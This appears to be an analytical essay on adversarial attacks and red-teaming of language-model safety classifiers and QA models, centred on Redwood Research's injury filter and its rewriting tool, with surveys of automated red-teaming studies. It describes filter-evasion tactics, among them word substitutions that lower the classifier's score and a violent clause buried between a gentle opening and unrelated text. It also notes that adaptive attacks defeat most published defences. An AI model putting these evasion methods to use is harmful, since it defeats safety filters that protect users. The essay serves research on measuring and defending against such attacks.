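| 3:27 | Starting text | – | 0.67 |
| 3:35 | "Took out his binoculars" becomes "snatched his rifle"; "building" becomes "bunker" | Substitutions | 0.27 |
| 3:35 | The man looks through the rifle's scope | Manual | Not recorded |
| 3:42 | "Rubble" becomes "overgrowth"; "search" becomes "ravage" | Substitutions | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | A new clause hopes for "just one" survivor | Manual | 0.11 |
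| 3:46 | The survivor becomes "That Lone Wanderer" | Substitutions and insertions | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | The Wanderer "clearly made it through the attack" | Manual | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | The Wanderer "secretly smuggled them toward the border" | Substitutions | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | "Ready to have to go" becomes "ready to go" | Manual | 0.0026 |
| 3:50 | The completion gets longer, with "not necessarily that many" | Both | 0.002 |

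Most of the drop in the score came from the substitutions. The four batches divided it by about 2.5, 4, 19 and 21, or roughly 4,000 in total. The two clauses the writer added by hand multiplied it by about 1.7 and 12, or 20 together. The last two edits each lowered it by about a quarter.

Replacing the binoculars with a rifle lowered the score, but the man was now looking through a rifle. The writer immediately fixed this by adding a scope. The log has only one score for 3:35, so it is unclear whether adding the scope changed the result.

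The two increases probably came from the meaning of the new clauses. Hoping for "just one" survivor suggests that everyone else is dead, and the word "attack" names a likely cause. Both clauses made the situation clearer to a human reader, and apparently easier for the filter to detect. The next batch of substitutions replaced the attack with a story about smuggling, and the score fell from 0.072 to 0.0034. A program that accepted only changes that lowered the score would have rejected both the writer's clauses.

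The substitutions also damaged the text. The final version has mid-sentence capitals in "Would" and "If", as well as in the Wanderer's title. Presumably the filter gave the capitalised forms lower scores, and the software ranked words only by their effect on the score.

The score was already below 0.05 at 3:46, but the writer continued for four more minutes. The likely reason is that this attack came from the final tests, where the limit for this filter was about 0.0021. The version that scored 0.0026 would have narrowly missed that limit, which the submitted version met. The attack took 23 minutes, about as long as the average tool-assisted attack in the later part of the training collection.

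The filter's score fell to 0.002 even though every version contains the word "bodies" and the bodies had become "mummified" and "rotting". The filter must therefore have relied heavily on the surrounding words. That is a weakness, but the submitted text is a doubtful example of it because its meaning is unclear. The speaker now expects to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that fog maze alone", which could mean searching among about a hundred corpses or running about as corpses might. He then adds that there were not necessarily that many. The log ends with the submission, before anyone else had labelled the text.

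### Borderline injuries and obvious ones

Many tool-assisted attacks described ambiguous injuries, especially when the filter was harder to fool. In one of three snippets the researchers picked at random from the last batch of training attacks, a man glared at his trouser leg as the fabric "darkened from inside". A careful reader can work out that he is bleeding, but the researchers called the description somewhat vague.

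The instructions may have encouraged this. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reports that contractors sought the lowest possible score for anything that still arguably counted as violence. The easiest way to lower the score is often to make the injury less certain, so the contractors had a reason to write borderline cases. But the researchers wanted *egregious failures*, in which the injury is severe and unmistakable but the score is still low.

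To counter this tendency, Ziegler and colleagues showed contractors how other people had labelled some of their snippets and monitored how often the answer was "Yes". At the start of the tool-assisted collection, 40% of the labels were "Yes", 30% "Unsure" and 30% "No". By the end, 70% were "Yes", 20% "Unsure" and 10% "No", though many of the "Yes" snippets were still borderline.

The best attacks, however, did contain obvious injuries. In one that the essay's writer saw, a couple enjoy a quiet moment before the man's knees explode and he dies instantly. The sentence then turns into a long string of pornographic search terms. The filter gave it a 0.04% chance of containing an injury. Redwood had several successes with this pattern of a gentle opening, a few words of extreme violence, and then text from an unrelated genre. The essay's writer suspects that the change of genre made the filter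 miss the violence.

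## Measuring how much time the tool saves

Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors as they attacked two classifiers, with and without the rewriting tool. The *baseline* classifier was trained only on the ordinary stories, and the *final* classifier was also trained on all three sets of adversarial snippets. The table gives the average working time per successful attack, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

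| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| Final | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

Against the baseline classifier, contractors took 13 minutes per failure with the tool and 20 without it, which made them about 1.5 times as fast (4.6 failures an hour instead of 3.0). Against the final classifier, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it, which made them about 1.7 times as fast (2.3 failures an hour instead of 1.4). They also told the researchers that the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

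If the four averages are independent, a rough calculation from their intervals puts the speed-up between 1.2 and 1.9 for the baseline classifier and between 1.1 and 2.5 for the final one. The tool almost certainly helped, but these ranges are too wide to tell whether the speed-up was larger for the stronger classifier. The time saved per failure grew from 7 minutes to 18 because each failure took longer to find. Over 1,000 failures of the final classifier, saving 18 minutes each would save 300 hours.

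Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, while contractors without it took 20 minutes to fool the baseline. Adversarial training therefore slowed attackers more than the tool sped them up. The intervals around these two estimates meet at 24 minutes, so the true difference could be small.

Contractors who wrote attacks by hand could still see the classifier's exact score, as Ziegler told Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. If the unaided contractors in the timed comparison could see it too, the speed-ups measure only what highlighting and ranked replacements add to a live score. The speed-ups might be larger relative to writers who learn only whether the filter accepted their text.

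### How the researchers kept time

The tool comparison was a small experiment, separate from the main evaluation. In the main evaluation, contractors spent 14 days attacking the baseline classifier and three later ones, each trained with another set of attacks added to the data. All the contractors had the tool, because the evaluation was meant to test whether training had made the classifiers harder to fool.

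The paper describes the tool comparison as a single experiment, but its two averages with the tool, 13 and 26 minutes, match those Redwood had already announced from the main evaluation. The researchers probably reused those results and collected new timings only for the unaided work. That would explain why the intervals with the tool are so much narrower, but it would also mean that the aided and unaided contractors worked at different times. The comparison would then understate the tool's benefit if the unaided group had already practised on the main evaluation, or overstate it if they were newcomers.

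Contractors in the main evaluation clocked in when they started, and the software clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. The researchers then calculated

time per failure = total working time ÷ number of attacks that other people confirmed.

If a contractor works for two hours and submits six snippets, and five turn out to describe an injury, the time per failure is 24 minutes. The two hours include time spent on the rejected snippet and on any snippets the contractor gave up on. Adversarial NLI's published times probably leave out much of the time spent on such unsuccessful attempts.

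Each day, the researchers randomly assigned every contractor to one of the four classifiers without telling them which. A contractor who knew that day's target was the toughest might have tried harder or given up sooner. Random assignment also gave each classifier about the same number of working hours. If everyone had attacked a fixed number of snippets per classifier, a person who was unusually slow against one classifier would have spent more hours on it and raised its average time. Spending a whole day on one target let contractors learn its particular weaknesses, as a real attacker would.

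The two classifiers in the table had almost the same threshold. To succeed, an attack had to score below 0.174% on the baseline or below 0.18% on the final classifier. The researchers chose both thresholds so that filtering would barely affect the quality of the stories.

Two other contractors labelled each submission, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed an injury in about 1,330 of the 1,584 submissions (84%). At the reported speeds, this is 300 to 500 hours of work.

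The 84% is probably too high. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers, these labels had no "Unsure" option, so people had to choose "Yes" or "No" even when in doubt. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that many fairly borderline attacks therefore counted as successes. By the end of the training collection, when "Unsure" was still available, labellers had answered "Yes" to only 70%. At that rate, each time per failure would be a fifth longer, so 26 minutes would become 31. The speed-ups would stay the same unless doubtful cases were more common with the tool than without it.

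The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recorded attempts and seeing how much the average varied. This treats each attempt as independent, but one contractor may account for many attempts and use the same trick in most of them.

### From "1000x cheaper" to twice as fast

Redwood made more modest claims about the tool as 2022 went on. When it first announced its results, it compared using the tool to sampling at random. Finding one injury that the baseline classifier let through meant labelling about 30,000 random examples, at a cost of about $10,000. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one, which cost about $8. Redwood described this as "about 1000x cheaper".

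A reader objected that the comparison was unfair, because contractors without the tool would also find failures far faster than random sampling does. The later timings support this objection. At the same hourly rate, 20 minutes of unaided work costs about $12, roughly 800 times less than random sampling. Asking a person to look for failures therefore accounts for a factor of about 800 in the 1,250-fold saving from $10,000 to $8, and the tool multiplies that by only 1.5.

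Another reader asked whether the project had worked at all, since training had only doubled the time an attack took. A team member replied that Redwood had made more progress on attacking than on defending, and that the replacement tool seemed to speed up the attack by "something like 10x". The team member added that they had not measured this speedup as rigorously.

The tenfold figure probably comes from an informal test in an early version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues. One contractor attacked a classifier trained on the hand-written and paraphrased attacks, spending up to 30 minutes on each snippet and skipping unpromising ones. With the tool, the contractor submitted a snippet every 7 minutes, and labellers confirmed a failure every 20 minutes. Without it, the contractor produced one confirmed failure in three and a half hours.

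A rate based on one success is very uncertain. Suppose this contractor's true unaided average was 44 minutes, the figure the later experiment found for the final classifier. We'd expect nearly five successes in three and a half hours, but one or none would happen by chance about one time in 20. This one contractor may also have been unusually dependent on the tool. The final paper replaced this test with the timed comparison.

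Redwood Research published the new result in a September 2022 follow-up, writing that the tool had made contractors "twice as fast" at finding weak adversarial examples. It also said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. Ziegler, writing as dmz, gave the same figure for the speedup when he conceded the reader's point about random sampling.

The measured speed-ups are below a factor of 2, which is plausible for the final classifier but slightly above the likely range for the baseline. For the kind of failure that contractors usually found, the data support a speed-up of about 1.5 to 2 times and rule out a tenfold one. This gain is modest compared with the sevenfold one that Bartolo and colleagues measured when their software suggested whole questions and answers, although their unaided writers had less reason to try hard.

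### What minutes per failure leave out

Ziegler and colleagues measured how long a person needs to find a new failure because failures in ordinary text had become too rare to distinguish the classifiers. On the large random sample, the best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss. The time needed to find a failure still varies between classifiers when misses are that rare, and it can keep rising as classifiers improve.

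The measured time saving applies only to one classifier and one method of attack. In the comments on the follow-up, a reader reported that GPT-3 correctly recognised one of Redwood's adversarial examples as violent when asked to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. He wrote that the relevant question was how easily someone could make a given model fail by using the tools to attack that model. A fair test of GPT-3 would have required a new set of attacks targeting it.

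Measuring minutes per failure also treats every confirmed injury equally, whether it is obvious or barely detectable. Redwood gives an example of a typical contractor's attack on the final classifier. In the prompt, a woman slits a man's throat after several attempts, and her companion Raiden remarks that she made hard work of it. In the completion, she replies that he made it look so easy the day before. A reader can infer that Raiden cut someone's throat too, but the completion doesn't mention that injury.

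Attacks on the more heavily trained classifiers tended to be vaguer, so the 13-minute and 26-minute figures are for failures that differ in clarity. Finding a failure as clear as those in the baseline classifier probably took more than twice as long in the final one, but the timings don't establish how much more.

Two failures found by researchers at Redwood were much more serious. In one, which took about an hour to find with the tool, a man is enjoying the flowers with his love when his heart explodes "and he died instantly"; before dying, he suggests using camouflaged ships and disguised pilots. In the other, which took about 40 minutes, the man's eyes explode and he calls for patrol vehicles and personal watercraft. The classifier gave this death a 0.10% chance of being an injury, well below the threshold.

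The two successes that the researchers chose to publish don't show how long a researcher needs on average to get an unmistakable death, because an average would also include the time spent on failed attempts. These two took only about one and a half to two times as long as the average contractor needed for a much weaker failure. They are also not independent. Their prompts are almost identical, down to a speaker called Katara, so whoever wrote the later one probably started from the earlier one.

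The researchers were also looking for the worst failure they could find, whereas the contractors' instructions had steered them towards borderline injuries. The researchers knew the system well too, and Ziegler and colleagues call it a serious limitation that the results depend so much on who is attacking. Nobody timed contractors told to find unmistakable deaths, so the contrast could come from skill, the instructions or both.

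Redwood guesses that the tool helps much more with failures of this kind. According to the follow-up, the passage after the man's death took several rounds of replacing words with the software's top suggestion, which would have been painstaking by hand. The guess also seems plausible because when a text only hints at an injury, almost any replacement can destroy the hint, so the writer has to check and repair the meaning after each change. Once the man has died in the first few words, the rest of the sentence can be about anything, and the writer can accept whatever lowers the score.

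A member of the team guessed that an unaided person would need at least several hours to find a clear failure. If that is right, the tool makes finding such failures at least about three times as fast, but Redwood did not test this. Testing it would require timing people of similar skill with and without the tool, and counting only failures that every reader recognises at once.

Time per failure also doesn't measure how varied the failures are. According to the follow-up, many contractors found simple tactics that they used repeatedly. The tenth use of a tactic counts as much as the first, though it reveals little new about the classifier. A tool that only helped people repeat known tactics faster would therefore look as good as one that helped them discover new ones.

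Redwood did not test the parts of the tool separately, so nobody knows how much of the time saved came from the highlighting and how much from the ranked replacements. In the attack the paper describes step by step, replacements produced most of the drop in the score, but the log doesn't record whether the highlighting led the writer to the right words. Evidence from other tools gives little reason to expect highlighting alone to help much. The ranked list could account for nearly all of the speed-up. Giving one group of contractors the list without the highlighting would have shown whether it does.

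## Multiplying human finds by machine

Even with the rewriting tool, a contractor needed 26 minutes on average to find one failure of Redwood's final classifier. A language model can write a short text in seconds, so researchers have used language models to write variants of failures people had already found, or to search for failures on their own. In both cases, a person or a machine still has to check whether each new text is a real failure.

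### Paraphrasing the hand-written attacks

Redwood used GPT-3 to enlarge its collection of hand-written attacks. Ziegler and colleagues gave the model each attack snippet with a few worked examples and instructions to change the names and details, keep the key events, and preserve any implied injury in the last sentence. They discarded paraphrases that their classifier already rejected as injurious and kept sampling until it had accepted 5 to 10 paraphrases of each snippet. Contractors then labelled the accepted paraphrases.

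The contractors found an injury in only 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases used for training, compared with 46% of the hand-written snippets. The researchers must have paraphrased the harmless snippets too, since the 690 or so with an injury would have produced at most 6,900 paraphrases, so some of the paraphrases without an injury came from snippets that had none. But if GPT-3 had always preserved the meaning, about 46% of the paraphrases would have contained an injury, which means more than half of the expected injuries were missing.

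The screening probably makes GPT-3 look worse at paraphrasing than it was. Suppose it writes 100 paraphrases of an injurious snippet and keeps the injury in 80 of them. The classifier recognises most of these injuries and passes only 16 of the 80, but it passes 19 of the 20 paraphrases without an injury. Of the 35 that pass, 16 (46%) describe an injury. Since 46% of the original snippets were injurious, the overall share would be 46% of 46%, or 21%, which is what Redwood found. GPT-3 could therefore have changed the meaning in as few as a fifth of its paraphrases. It must have changed some, because the researchers collected a similar number of passing paraphrases from every snippet, so screening alone could not have lowered the share so far.

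A paraphrase could easily lose the injury, because Redwood's definition required the injury to occur in the last sentence. Even one of the worked examples in the instructions to GPT-3 may have lost it. In the original, Ed tugs at a tentacle until "a small section broke off". In the example paraphrase, John pulls at a squid's tentacle with his spear and "It broke loose easily", which could mean that the tentacle came off or only that it slipped free.

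People checked the paraphrases, so those without an injury went into the training data with the correct label. They were probably of little use, since the classifier had already accepted them as safe. But the method also produced about 2,600 injurious texts, nearly four times as many as the contractors had written by hand. If a person needs half a minute to label a snippet, finding each injurious text took about two and a half minutes of reading. These texts were all variations on the contractors' ideas, so paraphrasing supplied more examples of known weaknesses but was not a search for new ones.

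### Rewarding disagreement

Redwood's attempt to have a language model write attacks from scratch produced many false alarms and repetitive text. Both problems came from the reward. Since no program could reliably recognise an injury, the researchers rewarded disagreement between two classifiers. If *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the two scores, the simplest reward of this kind is

$$R(x) = |f_A(x) - f_B(x)|$$

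When the classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the reward does not depend on which one. The scores in this table are invented to show the problem.

| Text | Score from A | Score from B | Reward | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He cut his pinkie" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | B misses an injury |
| "He cut his sandwich" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | B raises a false alarm |
| "After the saw slipped, he could only count to nine on his fingers" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Both miss an injury |

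Redwood wanted texts like the pinkie sentence and the saw sentence. The reward is as high for the sandwich sentence as for the pinkie sentence, and it is close to zero for the saw sentence because both classifiers make the same mistake on it. Similar models often make the same mistakes, as Adversarial NLI had shown with its copies of RoBERTa.

False alarms are also much easier to find than missed injuries. On Redwood's large sample of ordinary stories, the baseline classifier missed two injuries but rejected 25.5% of the harmless excerpts, or about 12,000 false alarms for every miss. The ratio is so high partly because Redwood set a very low threshold, and large disagreements between two classifiers would be rarer. Still, a model that generates many texts will produce false alarms first, and training then makes it write more of them.

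The texts became repetitive because training maximises the average reward, Σ *p*(*x*)*R*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model writes text *x* and *R*(*x*) is the reward for that text. The average is highest when the model always writes the text with the highest reward. Writing a different text with a slightly lower reward brings the average down, so training discourages variety unless the researchers also reward it.

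Ziegler and colleagues tried two training algorithms but did not collect rigorous data on the experiment. Their results show what was wrong with this reward, but not whether a better one would work.

### Writing questions to fit known answers

In question answering, a program can choose the answer first and then write a question to fit it, which gives it at least a provisional label. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used this to turn the roughly 30,000 human-written training questions in AdversarialQA into a set about ten times as large. Some of the same researchers later built the assistant that suggests questions to human writers. Here no person wrote or checked the generated questions one by one. The software worked in four steps:

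1. It took passages from Wikipedia, either those in SQuAD or additional ones. The researchers removed the 0.3% of additional passages that shared text with the tests.
2. It picked out stretches of text that could be answers.
3. BART, trained on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions as well as the adversarial ones, wrote one question for each answer.
4. Six question-answering models tried to answer each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the software kept it. Otherwise, if at least two agreed on an answer, the software made that the new label. It discarded the rest.

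For the second step, a network calculated the probability that an answer starts at token *i* and ends at token *j*:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i \cdot e_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

*s<sub>i</sub>* and *e<sub>j</sub>* are lists of *d* numbers representing the two tokens, and σ converts the result into a probability. Because each stretch gets its own probability, the software can select overlapping answers, such as "Denver Broncos" and a longer phrase that contains the name.

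Some of these generated questions also failed to match their answers. According to one passage, Derek Jacobi reintroduced the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*, and John Simm then took over the role. For the answer "Derek Jacobi", a generator trained on one part of AdversarialQA produced a question about who had replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor. In a check of 30 questions per generator, 23 were valid when BART was trained only on adversarial questions, and 28 when it was trained on both adversarial and non-adversarial questions. Bartolo and colleagues observe that attempts to generate complex questions often produced ones that didn't match the answer.

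The fourth step, filtering and relabelling the questions, undid much of the damage. A model trained on the unfiltered questions scored 45.4 out of 100 on the AdversarialQA questions that people had written to fool BERT. Training on the filtered and relabelled questions raised the score to 58.7, even though the dataset had shrunk from 567,000 questions to 381,000. A stricter rule that kept only questions all six models answered as intended gave 54.6. Relabelling keeps some of the hardest questions, which the stricter rule discards, but it risks attaching wrong answers to them.

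This kind of vote would not have solved Redwood's problem. If six injury classifiers all accept the saw sentence, a vote labels it safe, and training on that label reinforces the mistake. Voting can correct errors that the models make independently, but not the errors they share, which are the ones someone attacking a safety filter most wants to find.

For the final comparison, the researchers trained a model on 314,811 synthetic questions and then on the human-written ones. It scored 2.1, 3.5 and 4.9 points higher on the three parts of AdversarialQA than a model trained only on the human-written questions. Collecting more human questions might not have achieved this, since going from 8,000 to 10,000 had added only half a point. But synthetic questions could not replace the human ones, because models trained only on synthetic questions stayed 2 to 8 points behind.

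Bartolo and colleagues then let crowd workers attack the models, randomly assigning each worker to one of four without telling them which. Workers could write up to 50 questions and earned $0.20 per question, plus $0.50 for each confirmed failure. An expert checked every question that seemed to fool the model. The last column of the table gives the average time per question divided by the error rate over all questions.

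| Training data | Questions asked | Error rate, all questions | Error rate, average over workers | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 705 | 21.4% | 20.7% | 7.6 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 798 | 15.5% | 17.6% | 10.3 |
| With 314,811 synthetic questions added | 820 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 28.0 |
| With 1.5 million more from other passages | 769 | 9.2% | 12.3% | 15.4 |

The paper's main result is a drop in the model's failure rate from 17.6% to 8.8%, averaged with equal weight for each worker so that a few prolific ones don't dominate. The working time per failure changed more, rising from 10 minutes to 28. Workers facing the model trained with 314,811 synthetic questions also spent longer on each question, perhaps because their usual tricks had stopped working.

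This is stronger evidence than a higher score on old questions, because the workers could adapt to the model they were testing. The model trained on 1.5 million additional questions did worse than the one trained without them, but they failed only about 71 and 55 times, so the difference may be due to chance.

Whether the adversarial style of the synthetic questions caused the improvement is less certain. The trial did not include a model trained on an equal number of synthetic questions in the ordinary style. The extra training also raised the score on ordinary SQuAD questions from 90.2 to 94.3, so the model may simply have become better at answering questions in general.

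### Replacing the human attacker

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the whole attack on a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller classifier decided whether each reply was offensive.

Redwood could not do this because its target was also its best tool for detecting injuries. When the target is a chatbot, a separate classifier can often recognise an offensive reply that the chatbot failed to avoid. Human adversaries still contributed, because the researchers had trained this classifier on the conversations in which Xu and colleagues' workers provoked bots.

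In the simplest version, Gopher wrote 500,000 different questions for starting a conversation. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. Some of these were probably false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless replies, about 4,900 of the 18,444 would not be failures. Perez and colleagues recommend that when a classifier makes many such mistakes, people or other classifiers should check the replies it flags.

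The researchers then trained the question writer on its successes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each offensive reply it provokes, raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The model had discovered that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well, and it kept asking. This is the same collapse that Redwood saw, although the researchers had tried to prevent it by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point:

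$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Training minimises *L*. The first term falls as the questions provoke more offensive replies. KL measures how far the model's word choices have moved from the starting model's, and α sets the balance between the two. The questions about invisibility dominated at α = 0.3. At α = 0.4, the questions provoked fewer offensive replies but were more varied.

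With that setting, the automatic questions were about as varied and as successful as 2,598 opening questions from Xu and colleagues' workers. But the comparison put the workers at a disadvantage. They had written their questions for other bots and could not revise them against Gopher. The comparison also left out their follow-ups, even though Xu and colleagues had found that workers became more successful as a conversation went on. The automatic attacker had been trained on scores from the same classifier that judged the results.

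The human attackers also asked offensive questions more often. Such questions made up 36% of theirs, compared with at most 19% of those generated by reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. Perez and colleagues conclude that human and automated attacks are complementary, and these figures support that conclusion better than a claim that either is superior.

### People and programs since 2025

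In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be meaningfully compared only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the judge measures success accurately. They explain that whether the quantities are comparable depends on the attackers' goals, their resources and how successes are counted. They also point out that comparisons of attacks often involve unlike quantities, such as the best of many tries and a single try, though no medical researcher would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

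The largest comparison of human and automatic attackers has this problem. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where people try to make protected language models reveal a secret or break a rule. The data come from 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Crucible verifies success with a signed token, which is more reliable than using a classifier to judge replies.

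Users who worked by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried. Those who used only automated sessions solved 76.9%, and those who combined the two on the same challenge solved 63.1%. But an automated session contained 472.5 attempts on average, and a manual one contained 8. About 2% of attempts in the whole dataset succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, 8 attempts would include at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 attempts almost always would. Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed, but the difference in the number of attempts could by itself give automation a large advantage.

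The users also chose their own methods. People who can write an attack program may be better attackers anyway. Some of those who combined methods probably turned to automation after failing by hand, which would lower the combined group's success rate. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise strategies and programs carry them out. That is plausible, but the purely automated group did best in their results.

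Their timings don't help much either. The paper reports that successful manual attacks were 5.2 times as fast as automated ones, but its median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes imply a factor of nearly 8. It also gives a manual solving time for a challenge that its table lists as never solved by hand. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and, according to *GreyZone* (2026), offers a service for automated attacks.

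Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models using three families of automated methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. They put no tight limit on computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

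Two of these defences rely on extra instructions or markings in the model's input. Fixed attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human participants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other, but these counts can't be compared with the 95% without the number of human attempts. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they were given. Nasr and colleagues consider expert humans the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but note that large human tests are expensive and that people vary in skill.

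One reliable method of attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence is secure, so when judging a defence, it matters more that the successful attacks are real than which attacker is better. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure that none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. *GreyZone* describes a further difficulty with AI agents, which can act as well as reply. An agent may appear to comply without carrying out the action, or do something harmful that its reply does not mention.

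*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people who test generative AI by attacking it. Eleven had high hopes for automated support but did not rely on the tools available to them.

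## Choosing the training mix and the number of rounds

Developers who have collected a model's failures must decide what share of the training data should be failures and how often to retrain the model that the writers attack. Both decisions call for comparing the failures with an equal amount of ordinary data, as in the data swaps for Adversarial NLI. Three other studies from 2020 and 2021 made that comparison and reached different conclusions.

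### Weaker and stronger models in the loop

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, collected questions about short passages three times, each time against a stronger model. They used BiDAF, a question-answering model older than BERT, then BERT, then RoBERTa, all trained on the ordinary questions in SQuAD. Workers received $2 for up to five questions that the model got wrong. They succeeded on 59% of attempts against BiDAF, 47% against BERT and 44% against RoBERTa.

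Each collection supplied 10,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. As a control, the researchers took 10,000 SQuAD questions on the same passages. They then trained new copies of the models on each set. The table gives RoBERTa's scores for overlap with the correct answers.

| 10,000 training questions | Test: SQuAD | Test: against BiDAF | Test: against BERT | Test: against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
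| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

RoBERTa did far better on adversarial questions after training on any of the adversarial sets than after training on SQuAD. The questions written against BiDAF, the weakest model, were the best training set overall. They were almost as useful on the hardest test as questions written against RoBERTa itself, and they lowered RoBERTa's SQuAD score by only 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 for the questions written against RoBERTa. BERT's results followed much the same pattern.

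BiDAF did not improve when trained on questions it had answered incorrectly. It scored 11.6 on new questions of that kind, compared with 15.7 after training on SQuAD, and its score on SQuAD itself fell by more than 30 points.

Some of the failures were specific to one copy of a model. A second copy of RoBERTa, trained on the same SQuAD data from a different random starting point, gave exactly the right answer to 16% of the test questions that the copy in the loop had failed. Its overlap score was 26.7, so retraining alone explains part of any gain on such a test, but it is not enough to explain a score of 41.0.

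Training only on adversarial questions hurt ordinary performance mainly because few easy questions were left. In a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57, compared with only 8 in the set written against BiDAF. Wrong answers in the training data may also have contributed. Bartolo and colleagues asked three other people to answer each test question and removed it if none of them gave the writer's answer. This removed 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa. Nobody checked the training questions this way, so the sets written against stronger models probably contained more wrong answers.

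The loss disappeared when the researchers combined 10,000 adversarial questions with all 87,599 SQuAD training questions. Adding the set written against RoBERTa barely changed RoBERTa's SQuAD score (from 86.3 to 86.5) and raised its score on the matching adversarial test from 26.7 to 45.9. With all three adversarial sets, it scored 86.9 on SQuAD and 52.7 on the same adversarial test. No model received 10,000 extra ordinary questions as a control, but these would probably not have had the same effect, because going from 10,000 SQuAD questions to the full set had raised the adversarial score only from 22.1 to 26.7.

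Mixing also changed which adversarial set was best. When combined with SQuAD, the questions written against RoBERTa gave better results on every adversarial test than those written against BiDAF. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the hardest questions overfits to them, and that adding ordinary questions prevents this.

### The randomised study

"Beat the AI" did not compare its workers with people writing ordinary questions at the same time under the same conditions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran that comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigning workers to write questions against BERT, against ELECTRA (a model of similar size), or with no model. The 741 workers wrote questions on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions,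 and the two adversarial groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The project cost about $50,000 and took seven months.

The researchers then built three training sets with the same number of questions on each passage. If three of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, they put those three in a "fooled" set, three drawn at random from the same five in a "random" set, and three from the ordinary writers in a third set. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They trained models on each set alone and combined with 23,100 older questions from Natural Questions, a dataset that BERT and ELECTRA had also been trained on.

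RoBERTa gives the cleanest comparison because this study never used it in the loop. This table averages its published scores over the three parts of AdversarialQA (the questions from "Beat the AI") and over MRQA's twelve outside datasets.

| Training questions | AdversarialQA | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, random | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, fooled | 45.5 | 51.0 |
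| Older questions only | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Older + ordinary | 42.2 | 61.4 |
| Older + adversarial, random | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Older + adversarial, fooled | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Training on adversarial data gave clearly better results on adversarial tests but worse results on the outside datasets. The gap on the outside datasets was small for the random set and large for the fooled set. Adding the fooled set to the older questions made RoBERTa do worse on MRQA than training on the older questions alone.

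The mix of questions explains much of this. Among 1,130 held-out questions from each set, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about other things. A model trained on their questions got less practice with dates and names, which still come up in outside datasets.

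The same shift helped on DROP, the MRQA dataset that most depends on reasoning with numbers. A sample of 100 questions from the random set included 18 numerical ones, compared with 7 in a sample of 100 from the ordinary set. RoBERTa scored 51.2 on DROP after training on the random set and 38.9 after training on the ordinary set. DROP's questions also came from adversarial collection, with BiDAF in the loop. Adversarial writing therefore moves the training data towards questions that are hard for the current model, and the new model improves on tests that contain more such questions.

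Kaushik and colleagues conclude from the gap between the random and fooled sets that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. But the two sets overlapped heavily. In the BERT training data, writers fooled the model with about 3.3 of the five questions per passage, so at least two-thirds of a random selection must have fooled it. The remaining third, the questions BERT answered correctly, was apparently enough to recover 4.6 points on MRQA.

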